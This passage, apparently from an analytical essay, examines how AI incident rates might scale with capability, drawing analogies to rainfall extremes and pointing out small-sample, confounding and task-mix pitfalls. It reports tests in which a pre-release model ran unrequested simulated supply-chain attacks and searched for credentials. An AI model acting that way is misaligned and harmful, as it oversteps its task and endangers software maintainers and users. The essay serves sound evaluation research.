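A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra ran without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so the 29.2 percent figure does not measure how often the public version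 would do this.

Two models are too few to test whether the rate rises by a constant percentage with each doubling of time horizon, because a curve of that form fits any two points exactly. The newer model had 4.6 times the rate of the older one. If its time horizon were twice as long, the increase per doubling would be about 360 percent, and if it were four times as long, about 115 percent.

The models also differ in more than capability. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the rewards, the instructions about staying within a task and the amount of safety training. Any of these could raise or lower the rate without making the model more capable. Comparing the models is like comparing rainfall at one station on a day in May and a day in July, which differ in more than temperature.

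Harmful behaviour can rise or fall with capability, depending on the test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, also describes a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If both models attempted the same number of tasks, Astra's rate was less than half of Sol's. Yet Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, a difference that a single index of harmful behaviour would hide.

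Chance can also produce large gaps when each model has few runs. In a different exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, an average of about 17 per model. With 17 runs each, rates near 29 and 6 percent would mean five incidents for one model and one for the other. If the models' true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six.

### More agents in the mix

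A more direct approach would be to copy the hydrologists and fit a record of real AI incidents to a measure of capability. Jones and colleagues do not attempt this, and neither do Murray and colleagues. The simplest version would be

I = E × r(x)

where I is the number of incidents in a year, E the number of tasks people give to AI, and r(x) the rate of incidents per task at capability x. Without a good count of E, an analyst cannot estimate r. If use tripled while the rate per task fell by 40 percent, incidents would rise by 80 percent, and a model that used capability as its only covariate would attribute the rise to capability.

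Knowing the total number of tasks would still not be enough, because the kinds of task change. A shift from steady rain to thunderstorms can steepen the trend in pooled rainfall extremes, and a shift from chat to agents could steepen a pooled trend in AI incidents in the same way. This is an inference from rainfall, not a measured result for AI, but the arithmetic is the same. In the following invented example, an agent task causes an incident 100 times as often as a chat because the agent can act without anyone checking each step.

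| | Earlier models | Later models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 100,000 chats | 1 | 0.8 | −20% |
| Incidents per 100,000 agent tasks | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Share of agent tasks | 5% | 25% | |
| Incidents per 100,000 tasks of both kinds | 6.0 | 20.6 | +246% |

Both uses become safer, but the combined rate more than triples because agent tasks make up a growing share of use. The increase in harm is real, and anyone planning for the total number of incidents needs to include it, but it is not the effect of capability on a given task. If the share of agent tasks later levelled off, the combined rate would fall by 20 percent with each new generation of models, while a fitted capability trend would still predict a steep rise.

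Better capability may itself cause the shift, because people hand more work to agents that can do it. An analyst could then count the shift as part of capability's total effect. But price, company policy and law also affect how many people use agents, so she would need to model the share separately, much as the proposed version of TENAX would model the number of thunderstorms.

Separating the two uses would require careful labels. In the German rainfall data, a loose definition of convective rain made the faster increase reappear. The label "agent" could similarly cover both a system that only searches the web and one that can spend money or delete files. If the more powerful systems became a larger share of agents, the incident rate for agents would rise even if no kind of agent became more dangerous.

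The same problem affects rare-behaviour forecasts. Jones and colleagues' method estimates C and k for one distribution of queries. If a new group of users sends riskier queries, the upper tail may come almost entirely from that group, and a line fitted to the earlier queries would not account for that group.

### Models now and models later

Many researchers compare AI systems that exist at the same time, because this is quicker than waiting for new ones. The equivalent in rainfall is day-to-day scaling, which was an unreliable guide to long-term change in the simulations by Sun and colleagues. Comparing existing AI systems could plausibly mislead about long-term change too, though this is again an inference.

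Suppose a developer sells a small model with a time horizon of one hour and a large one with a horizon of four hours. The small model causes 8 incidents per 100,000 tasks, and the large one causes 4 because the developer has spent more on its safety training. The rate appears to fall by 29 percent for each doubling of the horizon. A year later, both horizons are four times as long, and safety spending is unchanged. If safety training caused the whole difference, the incident rates stay at 8 and 4, but a forecast based on the first comparison would halve both.

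The error could also go the other way. Suppose developers give only their most capable models access to email, bank accounts and company servers. Those models would cause more incidents than weaker ones, even if weaker models would cause more with the same access. An analyst who attributed the difference to capability would overestimate the danger of a next generation with unchanged access.

AI researchers can test this more directly than hydrologists can. Nobody can rerun past weather with one factor changed, but a developer that has kept its old models can run them all on the same tasks, with the same tools and permissions. It can also give versions of one model different amounts of safety training and compare them at similar levels of capability. Repeating the rare-behaviour test on each model would show whether C and k change steadily with capability or mostly with training. These experiments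 could provide a slope for P under fixed conditions, but the calculation of expected harm also requires estimates of how many attackers there will be, what access people will give to AI systems and how defenders will respond, which the experiments could not provide.
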